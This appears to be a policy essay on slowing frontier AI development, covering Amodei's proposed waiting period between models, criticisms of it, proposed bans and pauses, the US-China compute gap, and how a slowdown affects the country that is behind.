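At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and a broader mechanism for slowing frontier AI development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

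Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It moved more than 100 employees to safety work, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial" (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not expect a short delay to ruin the company.

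A fixed wait between models has little effect when progress is slow but a large one when it is fast, which is useful in a law meant to prevent runaway self-improvement. Suppose each model takes 180 days to build, and work on the next can't start until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8%, and a 90-day wait by 50%. If AI later cut the building time to 30 days, a 90-day wait would quadruple the cycle, from 30 days to 120. However fast building became, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four cycles a year, and a 14-day wait to about 26.

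The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited. Even if all work stopped, it would take four 90-day waits to gain one year. A company might also split one large improvement into several small ones, so that no single model counted as much stronger. Evaluators would have to be inside the company to check which model its staff were using. American companies might accept this, but it is hard to imagine China letting foreign evaluators into its laboratories, or the United States letting Chinese evaluators into Anthropic. A waiting period is therefore much easier to introduce as national law than as a treaty.

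*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposal outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Karpf had raised a related concern in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), where he opposed letting the industry regulate itself. He agreed that competition was pushing companies to take risks, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

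The critics are right about the incentives. A company in the lead benefits if its rivals must slow down too, and a large company can afford audits more easily than a small one. But some of Amodei's other requests do not fit the charge of regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company looking for protection would usually ask for the opposite. The criticism is a good reason for Congress, rather than the companies, to decide how long the wait should be, but it doesn't show that waiting is a bad idea.

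### Caps, pauses and bans

Stronger measures have less support among the people who would have to adopt them. The European Union requires developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. This is a domestic form of declaring training runs, since developers report to a regulator rather than to a rival government. The United States and China have not agreed to declare their training runs to each other, let alone to cap them.

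Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so his case against a pause depends partly on a technical judgment that could change.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), objected that the bill would cover systems people already use. In November Casar named a narrower goal for the next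 Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI.

The bill combines a pause with a permanent ban, but an American law would not stop development in China. Passing it without a similar commitment from China would make sense only if building superintelligence were more dangerous to the United States than letting China build it first. Someone could believe this, particularly if they thought China was far behind or would follow the American example. Most supporters of a pause would prefer one that also binds China.

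The American public is closer to Amodei and Sanders than to Trump. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities in both parties, while only 8% think development is too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A politician could therefore support a slower pace without going against most voters. But neither result measures how much income or military advantage people would give up for it, and it is easy to favor slower progress when nobody has mentioned such sacrifices.

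### How far ahead is the United States?

The American lead looks much larger in chips than in models. Mahmood reports estimates that American AI companies are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He puts China's own production of AI computing power at about 4% of the American level, though he gives no source for either figure.

Epoch AI's study of Huawei's Horinger data centre supports the view that the hardware gap is large. Epoch AI estimated that the site, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so its main constraint is chips. The comparison suggests that China would find it hard to match the largest American training runs with its own hardware, although two sites can't show each country's total computing power.

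Chinese companies are far behind in chips but only months behind in models, partly because, in Mahmood's account, most of their computing power comes from American chips that they smuggle in or rent abroad. Better algorithms also help by reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. A developer with 7% of its rival's computing power can match the rival's present model once that requirement falls about 14-fold, which takes about 14 months if it falls tenfold a year and about 29 months if it falls threefold a year. The rival will have better models by then, but a 14-fold disadvantage in chips can still mean a lag of a year or two instead of a decade.

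### Widen the lead, then negotiate?

Mahmood describes a strategy, popular with American policymakers, of stopping chips from reaching China, extending the American lead to as much as two years, and only then negotiating. Beijing might decide that a poor deal now is better than a worse one later. Japan made a similar choice when it accepted a smaller fleet in 1922.

A longer lead would also give the United States more time to be careful. A 90-day wait imposed only on American companies would use up half of a six-month lead but an eighth of a two-year one. Amodei wants to slow American companies while withholding chips from China, and Mowshowitz notes that Amodei backs three bills to tighten the controls. Withholding chips would also leave China with fewer to put in a hidden data centre after a treaty is signed.

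The strongest argument against waiting is that it could take too long. Suppose the United States now leads China by nine months of American progress and wants to lead by 24. If Chinese progress stopped completely, the United States would need 15 months. If China kept going at half the American speed, the United States would need 30. It would need even longer if American companies slowed down. Amodei fears dangerous swarms of agents within six to 12 months, so the negotiations might start after the danger had arrived.

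China can also respond. AsiaOne quotes Bessent on the "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, as Chinese companies try to build their own hardware. He thinks they are probably many years behind, but each chip China makes weakens Washington's bargaining position. A longer American lead might also frighten Beijing more than persuade it, giving it a stronger reason to sabotage American projects or to reject any treaty as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

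Mahmood also holds that strategic arms control requires either parity or a weaker side that has given up on winning. If he is right, widening the lead would help only if it convinced China that it had lost the race. A two-year gap seems unlikely to do that.

Whether the United States and China should settle who is ahead before they negotiate depends on what they are negotiating. They don't need to settle it before setting up a hotline or comparing safety tests, because both benefit at once and delay only leaves them exposed to accidents for longer. Bargaining power matters more for a cap or a pause, where each country gives up something valuable. In November the United States tightened its chip controls and discussed AI risks with Xi in the same week, so it evidently can compete and negotiate at the same time.

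### Does a slowdown help whoever is behind?

Chinese officials have expressed interest in AI restraint for several years. A 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes warned that military AI could cause "strategic miscalculation" and damage the global balance. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. After Trump's visit to Beijing that May, an article from Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for AI cooperation as promising.

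China's leaders also have a selfish reason to worry about AI. Mahmood reports that the country's spy chief has called it a serious threat to Communist Party rule, and Lonergan finds that Beijing sees it as a danger to the party as well as to the country. This makes their interest in restraint more believable, but the party could respond by controlling AI at home while developing it as fast as possible. None of these statements includes an offer to limit what China builds.

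Dodge and Hochberg have a simpler explanation. China is behind in both models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China as much technology as possible and to move as quickly as it can.

They are right about a slowdown that only one side observes. If both sides comply, the result depends on the terms. Suppose again that the United States is nine months ahead:

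- **Both stop where they are.** The gap stays the same for as long as the agreement lasts, which favours the United States.
- **Both accept the current American level as a ceiling.** China catches up in nine months at the American pace, and the lead disappears.
- **Both continue at half speed.** China now needs 18 months to reach the current American level, so the lead doubles when measured in time.

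A slowdown does not automatically help the country that is behind. It can help if that country finds it easier to copy existing methods than to invent new ones, because it would keep learning from its rival while the rival moved more slowly. The United States would also lose its lead under a common ceiling, which is the limit China would find easiest to accept. A freeze would protect that lead, so China would probably refuse it unless it received something in return, such as access to chips for running existing models.
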